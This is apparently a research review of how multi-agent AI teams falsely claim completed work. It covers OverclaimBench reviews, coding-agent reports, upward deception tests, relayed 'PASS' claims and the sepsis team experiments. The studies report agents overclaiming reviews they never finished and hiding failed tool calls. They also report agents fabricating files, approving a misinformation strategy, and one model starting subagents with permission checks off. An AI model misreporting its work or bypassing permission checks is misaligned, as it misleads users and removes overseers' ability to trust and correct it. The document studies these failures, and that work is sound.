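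In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in seven of those runs. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier remarked that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents typically responded by retrying or making a new plan, which changed the next action but not the mistaken belief behind it. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed it completely.

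That last result sounds damning, but the choice of sample nearly guarantees it. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and in each they traced the error that led to the failure. If a team had noticed that error and removed it, the run would probably have succeeded and never entered the sample. Agents did repair other errors in some of these same runs. So the study shows how uncorrected errors survive, and the fraction of errors that teams catch remains unknown. (Pitre and colleagues restricted their main sample in a similar way, to discussions that ended with a wrong answer.)

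Wang and colleagues also applied MAST's modes to the 95 failed runs. They found premature termination in 22 (23%) and each of the two verification modes in 44 (46%). Of the 95 runs, 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer. Many of the 72 were presumably false successes, but the study did not record whether the team claimed to be finished.

A separate instance of Claude annotated each transcript according to a written protocol. Wang and colleagues have no figures for agreement with human annotators on the full protocol. They could compare one item, because people had already marked the decisive mistake in every Who&When run. The step where Claude placed the start of the failure was within one step of that mark in 59% of runs and earlier than it in 42%. An earlier step is often reasonable, since a plan can contain a wrong assumption for some time before an agent acts on it. Wang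 and colleagues' judgements about remedies are more speculative. They think an independent judge that read the unused evidence would have reached 74% of the failures, but they did not rerun any team with such a judge.

### When the harness writes the answer

One finding of the study came from a plain text search of all 184 Who&When runs, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. Of these runs, 58 were of Magentic-One, whose orchestrator keeps a ledger of the team's progress. In 26 of the 58 (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected the orchestrator's request to update the ledger, which ended the agents' work. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written.

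The remaining 126 runs, from AG2 teams, had no such crashes, so the 45% applies only to one system in one setup. But the crashes are an unusually clear case of premature termination with a completion claim, and no agent was responsible for either. MAST has no failure mode for this. The Who&When annotators blamed the orchestrator in 4 of the 25 runs and another agent in 21, usually the web agent. A developer who trusted those labels would try to improve the web agent instead of fixing the script that returned an answer after a crash.

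### Newer models

The commercial models in MAST were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their failure rates are out of date as of December 2026. Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, but both of their collections date from 2025, so their study doesn't provide current rates either.

IBM Research and UC Berkeley's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* later applied MAST to 310 runs in which Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B handled simulated computer outages. In a related post, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) report an average of 2.6 failure modes per run for Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. They call verification failures "near-universal" and confusion about when to stop "a critical bottleneck".

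*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a breakdown for the same three models. It found incorrect verification in the following shares of runs:

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Poor checking distinguishes failed runs from successful ones much better here than in ChatDev and MetaGPT, at least for Gemini-3-Flash. A bad check may do more damage here because an agent diagnosing an outage has to decide for itself whether it has found the cause. However, these runs are long loops of tool calls, so they are safer to treat as evidence about individual agents than about teams.

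*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also lists how common each failure mode was "across our trajectories", with 6.2% for premature termination, 8.2% for no or incomplete verification and 9.1% for incorrect verification. These figures match the MAST paper's to the decimal, so they were almost certainly taken from it and shouldn't count as a second measurement.

No published dataset yet measures how often teams built on 2026 models falsely claim to have finished. Measuring this would require a sample of all their runs, including successful ones, with a record of what the team claimed, an outside check of the result, and the condition that ended each run. Commercial products are especially hard to include. The MAST researchers found that Manus, a closed general-purpose agent product, completed 60% of their programming tasks, but they had to leave it out of the collection because they could not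 obtain full transcripts of what its agents did.

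## Do final reports become more accurate when work is delegated to subagents?

In the only controlled experiment on this question, agents that had to use subagents opened more of the files they were reviewing, so fewer of their reports were misleading. But when some files stayed unopened, these agents were less likely than agents working alone to disclose it in the final report. Smyth and colleagues ran the experiment in 2026 as part of OverclaimBench, a set of tests that compares agents' reports with their transcripts.

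### Five reviews with planted defects

Each OverclaimBench task gives an agent a folder of files to review. The agent has to write a one-page brief and state how it scoped the review.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the configuration of a cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
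| Vet a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next sprint from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

All five tasks are feasible. The tools work, and the files for each task fit into the context window of every proprietary model in the study. The proofs take up 76% of the smallest window, and the files for each of the other tasks take up at most 27%, so limited context space doesn't explain why an agent skipped files.

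A file counts as *touched* if a tool result, such as a search result, shows an agent at least one line that appears in no other file. Seeing only the filename in a listing doesn't count. For runs with untouched files, a judge model reads the final report and a list of those files, then labels the report an admission, an omission or an overclaim. Smyth and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each incomplete run, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of these runs. Most disagreements were between omission and overclaim, which both count as misleading.

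The experiment covered twelve models, each run 20 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

### What the agents read and what they reported

In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and disclosed it in 152. Counting both false claims and omissions, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

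Some reports claimed far more reading than the model had done. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the payments service and wrote that it had read every one, "not a sample". It missed a defect in one of the 46 files it hadn't opened. But in another run, Opus 5 opened 87 of the proofs, stated how many it had read closely in each folder, and called the unread proofs in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

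The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to admit a gap. The models also misled in different ways. Opus 5 either admitted the gap or explicitly denied it, whereas Grok-4.6 did not mention it in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs and made an explicit false claim in only eight.

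The omissions are more debatable than the false claims. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but 85 of the files were never opened. Many readers would take the sentence to mean a full review, though a careful reader might not. Identifying the explicit false claims, which appeared in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, doesn't require that judgement.

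The count also favors the agents because OverclaimBench treats a run that touched every file as a complete review, even if it did not read every line. GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs and reported reading them all, but it had received only 57% of their lines. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

(The figures say little about runs that stop without delivering anything. Eight DeepSeek and Qwen runs ended without a review, some with a final message that work was still underway, and three DeepSeek runs ended early with no delegated review. Smyth and colleagues ran all eight again and used the new results.)

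### The defects that users would not hear about

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. Agents that didn't mention the files they had skipped missed 42.0% of the defects, and those that admitted skipping files missed 76.8%.

Agents missed defects because they hadn't read the relevant lines, not because of the false claim itself. They reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and 1.8% of the others. The gap between 58.2% and 32.4% also combines five tasks whose defects differ in difficulty, so it is a rough guide to the effect of an incomplete review.

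An agent can read the evidence and still miss the defect. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single faulty proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, then approved the proof and claimed to have checked the argument line by line.

### Requiring and forbidding subagents

In the main tests, agents could decide whether to delegate. Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. Among these two models' incomplete reviews, the agents explicitly overclaimed in 56% of those with subagents and 74% of those without. The lower rate with subagents could be due to the tasks themselves, because the agents delegated more on some tasks than on others.

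In the controlled experiment, Smyth and colleagues did not let the agents choose whether to delegate. They ran each of three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models 20 times per task under each of two instructions, for a total of 1,200 runs. One instruction told the agent to use subagents for "substantive portions of the work" and to synthesize their findings itself. The other told it to do everything alone. All the agents followed their instructions.

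Delegation improved the reviews. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of lines read rose from 67.0% to 87.3%. The agents reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%.

The effect on the reports' accuracy is easier to see in counts, calculated here from the percentages that Smyth and colleagues give for each model. Each column covers 300 runs.

| Result | Claude, alone | Claude, with subagents | GPT, alone | GPT, with subagents |
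|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 141 | 215 | 117 | 190 |
| Gap admitted | 56 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Gap left unmentioned | 0 | 18 | 69 | 67 |
| Complete review falsely claimed | 103 | 57 | 104 | 41 |

Across both families, misleading reports fell from 276 of 600 runs (46%) without subagents to 183 (31%) with them. Most of this improvement came from finishing the reading, since a team that has opened every file has no unread files to conceal. Sonnet 5 was the exception, with 45 misleading reports when it worked alone and 48 when it used subagents.

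Smyth and colleagues focus on a different figure, the share of *incomplete* reviews that were misleading. In the Claude models, it rose from 65% to 88% with subagents, a statistically significant increase. In the GPT models, it was already 95% and did not fall. With subagents, 83% to 100% of each model's incomplete reviews failed to disclose the gap.

Delegation made reports that mentioned no gaps more trustworthy, though still not very trustworthy. The chance that some file had gone unopened despite such a report was 52% if the agent had worked alone and 31% if it had used subagents. But when files had gone unopened, agents with subagents warned the user less often, in 12 of 195 cases compared with 66 of 342 for agents working alone.

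### Did delegation make the agents less candid?

Delegation may not have made the agents less candid. The two percentages are based on different sets of incomplete reviews, because delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones. Suppose an agent working alone would open 90 of the 240 proofs and admit it, but would open all 240 with subagents. Delegation then removes one honest admission from the set of incomplete reviews. If it mostly completes reviews of this kind, the misleading share of the remaining incomplete reviews rises without any agent becoming less candid.

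Delegation may have lowered the share of admissions by changing which tasks were left incomplete. In the main tests, admissions were more common in the proof review than in the other tasks, so the share would fall if delegation completed many of the proof reviews. The significance test allowed for differences between models but pooled the five tasks, so it can't rule this out. A comparison within each task would be more informative, though some groups would be small. For example, Opus 5 left only six reviews incomplete when it used subagents.

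Judging by the published averages, incomplete reviews also had smaller gaps with delegation, missing about 8% of the files when the agent used subagents and about 23% when it worked alone. An agent that has read a third of the proofs itself almost certainly knows that it skipped the rest, but an orchestrator may never learn that a subagent skipped a dozen files. The Claude results fit this explanation fairly well. With delegation, explicit false claims stayed at about two thirds of incomplete reviews, while admissions fell from 35% to 12% and omissions rose from zero to 21%.

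One result from the main tests counts against it. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. The size of the gap therefore doesn't seem to matter much when it comes to explicit claims. (Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but they did not test this.)

### Which agent introduced the error?

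The experiment can't answer this because OverclaimBench pools the reading records of all the agents in a team. Suppose an orchestrator and two subagents have 240 proofs to read, the team opens 200, and the final report claims that all 240 were read. One subagent may have skipped 40 proofs and claimed to have read them. Or it may have reported skipping them, and the orchestrator left that out of the final report. Or the orchestrator may never have assigned those 40 proofs to anyone. OverclaimBench would give all three runs the same label.

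Telling them apart would require comparing each subagent's message with that subagent's transcript, and then the final report with the messages. Smyth and colleagues captured the subagents' sessions, so they may already have the data. Their nine published examples of misleading runs don't help, because all of them were by agents working alone.

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a problem can go unreported between agents. An orchestrator asked a subagent to look up economic growth figures on the World Bank's website. The site's rules for automated visitors blocked the page, but the subagent didn't tell the orchestrator, which kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle.

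Stojanovska and colleagues compared single agents with orchestrators that saw only their subagents' final answers. The questions asked for facts such as publication years and growth rates. When the facts were old enough for the models to have learned them in training, both arrangements got 77% right on average. On newer facts, single agents got 75% right, and orchestrators that had to delegate got 66%. The gains from delegation in OverclaimBench therefore don't extend to every kind of task. Instructing subagents to report failed retrievals helped only a little. The study measured whether answers were correct, so it doesn't show whether the final reports admitted those failures.

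A claim can also be worded with more certainty as it passes between agents. In a coding session about an app that played no sound, a subagent suggested that one audio component *might* not be receiving a signal. In its final report, the delegating agent stated as fact that the component's output carried no audio data. Nothing in the session had isolated that component as the cause.

### Reports in real coding sessions

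The audio case is one of hundreds that Yang, He and colleagues collected for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). The cases come from SWE-chat, a set of conversations with coding agents that developers chose to publish. The study is about single agents reporting to people, although some of the agents delegated parts of the work. It leaves multi-agent systems to future research.

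The researchers first looked for claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 of these claims by comparing them with the session records. In 235 (69%) the agent had overstated its success. The most common kind, with 110 claims, was work described as complete when a required part was missing. In 71 the code didn't work under some condition that the agent had promised to handle, and in 56 the agent had treated an intermediate result, such as a passing test, as proof that the whole thing worked. (Two claims belong to more than one kind.)

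In one case, a developer wanted changes added to an existing pull request, which is a proposal to merge code into a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had not invented any work, but its claim of success was false, and checking only the tests would not have revealed the error.

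Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes.

Claims that users caught and agents admitted can't show how common the problem is, so Yang and colleagues also drew a random sample of sessions and took one report from each. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. That figure includes faulty technical explanations and claims that went beyond the evidence but may have been true, so it isn't a rate of false completion. The nearest figure from OverclaimBench is that 55% of all its runs had a misleading report. OverclaimBench's tasks were meant to be demanding, so a lower figure for ordinary coding work is plausible, but the two studies counted different things.

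Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unfaithful claims in the sampled reports, and that sessions may have left no logs when the developer abandoned the work. Either problem would make 37% an underestimate. The developers were also early adopters working in public repositories, so the figure may not hold for company code.

The researchers used their categories to build a detector that compares a report with the transcript before it. The detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims in the random sample, and 91% of its flags were correct. It uses GPT-6 Astra, which found 60% when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. The researchers defined the categories and labelled the test claims themselves, so the detector may do worse on claims labelled by other people.

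### Tasks that could not be completed

OverclaimBench and SWE-chat mostly contain work that an agent could have finished. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested what a single agent reports when it can't. They built 200 tasks with a deliberate obstacle in each, such as a broken tool, and gave them to eleven models from 2025 or earlier. They call it *upward deception* when the final report makes the task look more successful than the transcript does:

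Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the final report and τ is the full record of the run. The function Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds when the report indicates success but the record shows failure. Despite the name, it doesn't require evidence that the agent meant to deceive.

| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average across models |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
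| The file lacks the necessary information | Answered without saying so | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | Did not report the failed download | 72.1% |
| The file to download does not exist | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% |

When the file didn't exist, agents wrote a fake version and presented it as real in 45% of tasks. GPT-5 always reported that the file was missing. But when it lacked a download tool, it failed to report the problem in 72.5% of tasks, so a model that reliably reports one obstacle may not report another.

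Some of these rates partly reflect the instructions. Many of the file-reading tasks required a strict answer format, such as one option from a list, which left the agent little room to mention a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell by 22 to 40 percentage points. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also reduced the rate, from 64% to 25% for one DeepSeek model, from 83% to 50% for Kimi-K2 and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. Guo and colleagues call these reductions "limited" in their abstract, which seems too pessimistic, though a rate of 25% to 50% is still high for agents explicitly told to report problems.

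A subagent with a broken tool is in much the same position as the agents in Guo and colleagues' experiments, since the orchestrator often sees only its final message. If the orchestrator requires a fixed format with no field for errors, such as a list of values, the subagent may be more likely to leave out the failure. The agents in the experiments reported to a user, so the results don't show whether an orchestrator would notice the omission.

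## Why do agents in a team accept each other's word instead of checking?

If a subagent's message leaves out a failure, the orchestrator can discover it only by checking something else, such as the output folder or the test results. Orchestrators and other agents on the team often don't check, partly because of what the message leaves out and partly because of how the team divides the work.

### From the coder to the user

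Suppose the coder in the invented example runs a script on the 40 files. The script converts 31 of them and prints a warning for each of the other nine. This is what might happen to that result on its way to the user:

| Where | Text | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| The coder's transcript | 31 lines reading "converted" and nine reading "skipped: unknown header" | Nothing |
| The coder's message to the orchestrator | "I ran the script on all 40 files and it finished. A few had unusual headers." | The result for each file, and the word "skipped" |
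| The orchestrator's report to the user | "All 40 files have been converted." | The headers, and the fact that only the coder had looked |

Everything in the coder's message is true. The false claim first appears in the orchestrator's report. The orchestrator could have avoided it by asking what happened to the files with unusual headers, but the message gave it little reason to ask, because "it finished" seems to refer to the conversion when it referred only to the script.

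A relayed claim can also look better supported than it is, because two agents now stand behind it. Suppose the coder finishes the job in 70% of runs and always reports this, but also reports that it has finished in half of the runs where it hasn't. Then

P(finished, given the coder's report) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

If the orchestrator repeats every such report, the probability is still 0.82, because the orchestrator has added no evidence. If it instead makes a check that catches 80% of the false reports and never rejects a true one, the probability rises:

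P(finished, given the report and the check) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.96

Accepting the report anyway can be reasonable. An orchestrator delegates partly to save its own time and context, and it saves neither if it then repeats all the work. Fully checking a long literature search might take as much time and context as the search did. But many useful checks take little effort, and listing the output folder to look for missing or empty files takes one command. The effort of checking therefore better explains why orchestrators don't check everything than why they sometimes check nothing.

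### The statement about Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Opus 5, acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims unchecked. That acknowledgement came from another model, Claude Mythos 5. Before publication, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the card's alignment section and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft left out anything important.

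Mythos 5 replied that the draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. It based its point about relayed claims on "internal reports and preliminary measurements". It recommended that Anthropic acknowledge how little its automated behaviour tests covered multi-agent settings.

Anthropic printed the review, called it "broadly reasonable" and said that it planned to analyse such settings in future. It didn't print the measurements, so the statement establishes that the behaviour occurs but gives no idea of how often. (Mythos 5 could also send out subagents to do parts of the review. The sentence about relayed claims may itself be a relayed claim.)

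Mythos 5's other main criticism in the review was that the draft understated internal measurements of Opus 5 making confident claims and later retracting them. This makes the behaviour more worrying, because a subagent often sends one final message and stops. A user in a long conversation may get the retraction in time, but an orchestrator would receive only the confident claim.

Newer models may do better. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. The only misbehaviour with subagents mentioned in the summary is that, in very rare cases, Mythos 5.1 started them with their permission checks switched off. If each agent made fewer false claims, an orchestrator would have fewer to pass on. But a model can be accurate about its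 own work and still believe subagents too readily, and the reported result doesn't measure that tendency.

### How "tests: pass" becomes a test result

Agents also report to software, which may accept a claim with no scrutiny at all. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, give the example of a function that reads an agent's report and approves it if the text "tests: pass" appears anywhere. Here is the function with three invented reports:

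```
def validate_output(report):
    return "tests: pass" in report

"tests: pass"                           -> True
"tests: pass (expected, not yet run)"   -> True
"All 212 tests succeeded"               -> False
```

The function accepts the second report although no test has run, and rejects the third although every test succeeded. A stricter format would fix both errors. It wouldn't help with the first report, because an agent can write "tests: pass" in the right format without running any tests.

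This is the same kind of text search that ends some AutoGen conversations. In those conversations a match only stops the run, but here later steps in the process rely on it as evidence about the code.

Romanchuk and Bondar explain the error by distinguishing between a *coordination contract* and a *verification contract*. Under a coordination contract, the harness guarantees that the agents followed the agreed procedure. In their example, a session counts as complete if the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open, and the declaration has held for at least two confirmations. None of this requires anyone to run a test or even compile the code. A verification contract would guarantee something about the product. They see nothing wrong with a harness that only coordinates agents, and place the error at the point where the next program or person takes "complete" to mean "correct".

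The status can then travel a long way. A coder writes "tests: pass", a script turns the text into a green mark, and a human reviewer approves the change because the mark is green. If the change later breaks something, the reviewer can point to the automated checks, the checks rest on the agent's report, and the harness confirmed only that the agent had finished its procedure. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a *responsibility vacuum*, which they define for a decision D as follows:

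vacuum(D) holds if D occurred, and there is no entity E with both authority(E, D) and capacity(E, D)

Authority is the formal right to make the decision. Capacity is the ability to understand, in the time available, the decision and how it could go wrong. The reviewer in the example has authority but may lack capacity. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person can review six changes an hour. If a group of agents produces 60 an hour, the reviewer has one minute for each and will probably spend it looking at the green mark.

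Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that more automated checks make this worse, because each check adds another mark that is quicker to read than the code, so reviewers spend less of their limited time on the code. This seems too strong as advice. Unlike a check that only reads a status field, a check that runs the tests will catch some faults even if nobody reads the code. Their paper is a conceptual argument with schematic code and no measurements, so it can't show how this gain compares with the loss of attention.

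The argument that agents lack the time or access to check also fits human reviewers better than orchestrators. A person's hours are limited, but an orchestrator can often start another agent or run the tests itself. In many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent already had the evidence against the error, but no agent mentioned it. Lack of time or access doesn't explain those cases very well.

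### Ten "PASS" claims on a live platform

In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) compared past announcements of fixes with the code. The announcements came from AITRAP, a live platform on which 19 agents work on problems. A privileged account there tells all the agents when it has fixed something in the shared code, often with the word "PASS" or a tick. It sent 179 announcements between 31 August and 12 October 2026, in which Lei and Lei found 18 distinct fixes. Ten were changes to particular files. The other eight concerned the system's behaviour, which nobody can confirm just by reading code.

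They ran these checks on the ten:

| Check | Passed |
|---|---|
| The announcement named a file and a safeguard, so that another agent could look for it | 8 of 10 |
| Someone had modified the file at or after the time of the announcement | 7 of 10 |
| The safeguard was in the named file | 6 of 10 |
| The safeguard was somewhere in the code they searched | 8 of 10 |

Of the eight announcements detailed enough to follow up, four led to a file where the check didn't find the safeguard. Lei and Lei conclude that other agents shouldn't treat "PASS" as an observation.

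The conclusion is sensible, but the four failures are less serious than they sound. In two, the safeguard was in a different file from the one named. In the third, it was in a file with the right name, in a directory that the search had left out. In the fourth, Lei and Lei later found the safeguard in the file that the announcement named, and they now call that failure "not reproducible" because they can't say which rule produced it. By their own account, all ten safeguards existed, and the audit contains no clear case of an invented fix.

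A safeguard outside the named file may protect nothing, or it may work and the announcement may just give the wrong filename. Lei and Lei can't tell which from the code alone. They also didn't run the code, so for the six successes they confirmed that the named file contained a safeguard, but not that it worked.

The check on modification times is the weakest of the four. If an account fixes a file and then announces the fix, the file's modification time should be earlier than the announcement. A careful fix that nobody touched again would fail this check, and a file that someone later edited for another reason would pass.

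Ten claims are also very few, and the 95% confidence interval for the six successes runs from 26% to 88%. Lei and Lei point out that these ten were all the claims of this kind in the record, so the interval matters only for generalising to other systems. Generalising would also be risky because they were checking their own platform, and it isn't clear how much of the error came from a language model. They disclose that the human author operates the announcing account, whereas two other accounts they run are language-model agents.

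They warn that an agent may skip its own precautions after reading a false "PASS". That is plausible, but the audit looked only at the announcements, not at how other agents responded to them.

### Narrow assignments

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on ten consulting assignments and two software projects. In each task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones.

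In the transcripts, dividing the task appeared to be part of the cause. A manager gave each agent a narrow piece, and agents tended to miss constraints the manager didn't include. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches mostly didn't. So a team can lose information when a manager delegates work as well as when subagents report back.

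Agents also deferred to each other. One of the software projects was a program to recommend news articles, some of them false. In one run, the agent writing the evaluation script came up with a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent responsible for ranking to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced ranking but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

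Sometimes an agent did object, but it made no difference. In the consulting teams, agents who raised ethical concerns by email got no response from colleagues, who were busy with their own parts and then left the objectors out of later emails. A team can therefore deliver work without addressing a problem that one of its agents has noticed.

Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful, because each assumes that the problem belongs to someone else. Social psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in bystanders to emergencies in 1968. The suggestion, made in April, was an interpretation of transcripts, and several of the same researchers then tried to measure the effect.

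### One manager and eight coders

Srinivasan and colleagues used one of the earlier study's software projects, a program that decides whether to treat intensive-care patients for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The agents had records of 400 patients. The researchers scored the finished program on another 100, 28 of whom had sepsis.

Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of sepsis cases and costs no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both. Catching 27 of the 28 cases, even without treating anyone unnecessarily, costs

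(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

and staying within $1,000 leaves room for only 14 treatments, which is enough for half the cases. The agents therefore had to choose, and the safety score is the share of sepsis cases that their program caught.

In the single-agent version, one coder did everything. In the basic team, a manager split the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders couldn't send messages, but they shared a folder and could run any code in it, so any of them could have tried the whole program on the 400 patients.

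For Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The basic team's absolute score with Mythos Preview must have been very low. One of the modified teams tested later scored 84 points higher. Since no score can exceed 100%, the basic team's programs can't have caught more than 16% of the cases on average, which one run on the training data would have made obvious.

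#### Testing, discovering and fixing

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered that it was missing patients, and tried to fix this. Testing required running the real program on real data and looking at the results. Reading a teammate's completion report did not count.

In the basic teams, an agent discovered the harm in an average of 27% of runs across the five models. Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested less often than the single agent, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they discovered. An agent that didn't try might *deflect* (agree that the problem needed fixing but name another agent who should do it), *rationalise* (argue that it didn't need fixing) or continue without comment.

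The researchers used a *mediation analysis* to test whether these behaviours account for the gap in scores. If single agents do better because they test, discover and fix more often, a team and a single agent that did the same amount of each should score about the same. The lead that remains between such runs needs another explanation.

| Runs compared | Single agent's lead over the basic team |
|---|---|
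| All runs | 24.1 points |
| Runs alike in testing | 18.4 points |
| Runs alike in testing and discovery | 16.8 points |
| Runs alike in testing, discovery and attempted fixes | 3.9 points |

These figures come from a regression that also adjusts for which model the agents used. The lead shrinks from 24.1 points to 3.9, and

(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

so the three behaviours together account for 84% of the gap. By far the largest drop comes in the last row. The order of the rows affects how the 84% divides up, and an agent can't fix a problem that nobody has discovered, but it does look as if discovering the problem isn't enough. With testing and attempted fixes held equal, runs in which an agent discovered harm scored 17.6 points *lower*. This is probably because a program has to be bad before anyone can discover that it is.

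The researchers randomly assigned runs to a team or a single agent, so the gap between the two is an effect of the arrangement. They didn't assign the testing and fixing, and they state that the 84% is therefore not a causal estimate. Some agents may have been more cautious in general, for example, and so both tested more and wrote programs that treated more patients. The analysis would then attribute some of the benefit of caution to testing.

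The labels may also be biased, because Sonnet 4.6 knew how many patients each program had missed when it labelled the transcripts. It had to support each label with a quotation and was told not to reason backwards from the outcome, but knowing the score may still have influenced its labels in doubtful cases. That would make the behaviours and the scores look more closely connected than they are.

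The share also varies between models. It was 79% for Mythos Preview and 56% for Opus 4.7, while Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap to account for.

#### What helped the team

The researchers then changed the team in various ways. The *safety lead* was one of the eight coders, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to edit any file. The *safety document* stated the safety requirements for the whole system, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. The table shows the improvement over the basic team in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, with the single agent for comparison.

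| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |

The combination of lead and document was the most reliable. It beat the single agent with four of the five models, and with Opus 4.7 it recovered about four fifths of the gap. Group chat helped only some models. It closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview and did nothing for Opus 4.6, and a developer couldn't have known in advance which models it would help.

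Peer review did not reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were separate agents, other coders or the manager, and whether or not they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling each of the eight coders that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap either, although giving that responsibility to a single agent had worked. This result fits the idea that responsibility weakens when agents share it.

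The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. The three behaviours account for 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. Teams with the document tested no more than before. The researchers infer that the document made each coder more cautious within its own module, which would raise the score even if no agent ran the whole program.

#### How far this extends to false completion

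The study measured how many patients the program caught, not what the agents reported about it. A coder that finishes its module and accurately reports this has made no false claim, even if the whole program is useless. Since no program could meet both goals, a low safety score also doesn't show that the work was unfinished. The link to false completion is an inference, though a fairly direct one. If no agent runs the finished program, none has the evidence to contradict a report that it works.

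The explanation also explained much less of the gap on the other software task, the news recommender. The single agent led teams by 12.4 points, and 10.4 points of that lead remained after adjusting for testing, discovery and fixing. These behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. Teams discovered the harm in about 7% of runs on average, and in none with Mythos Preview. Yet Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the largest on sepsis.

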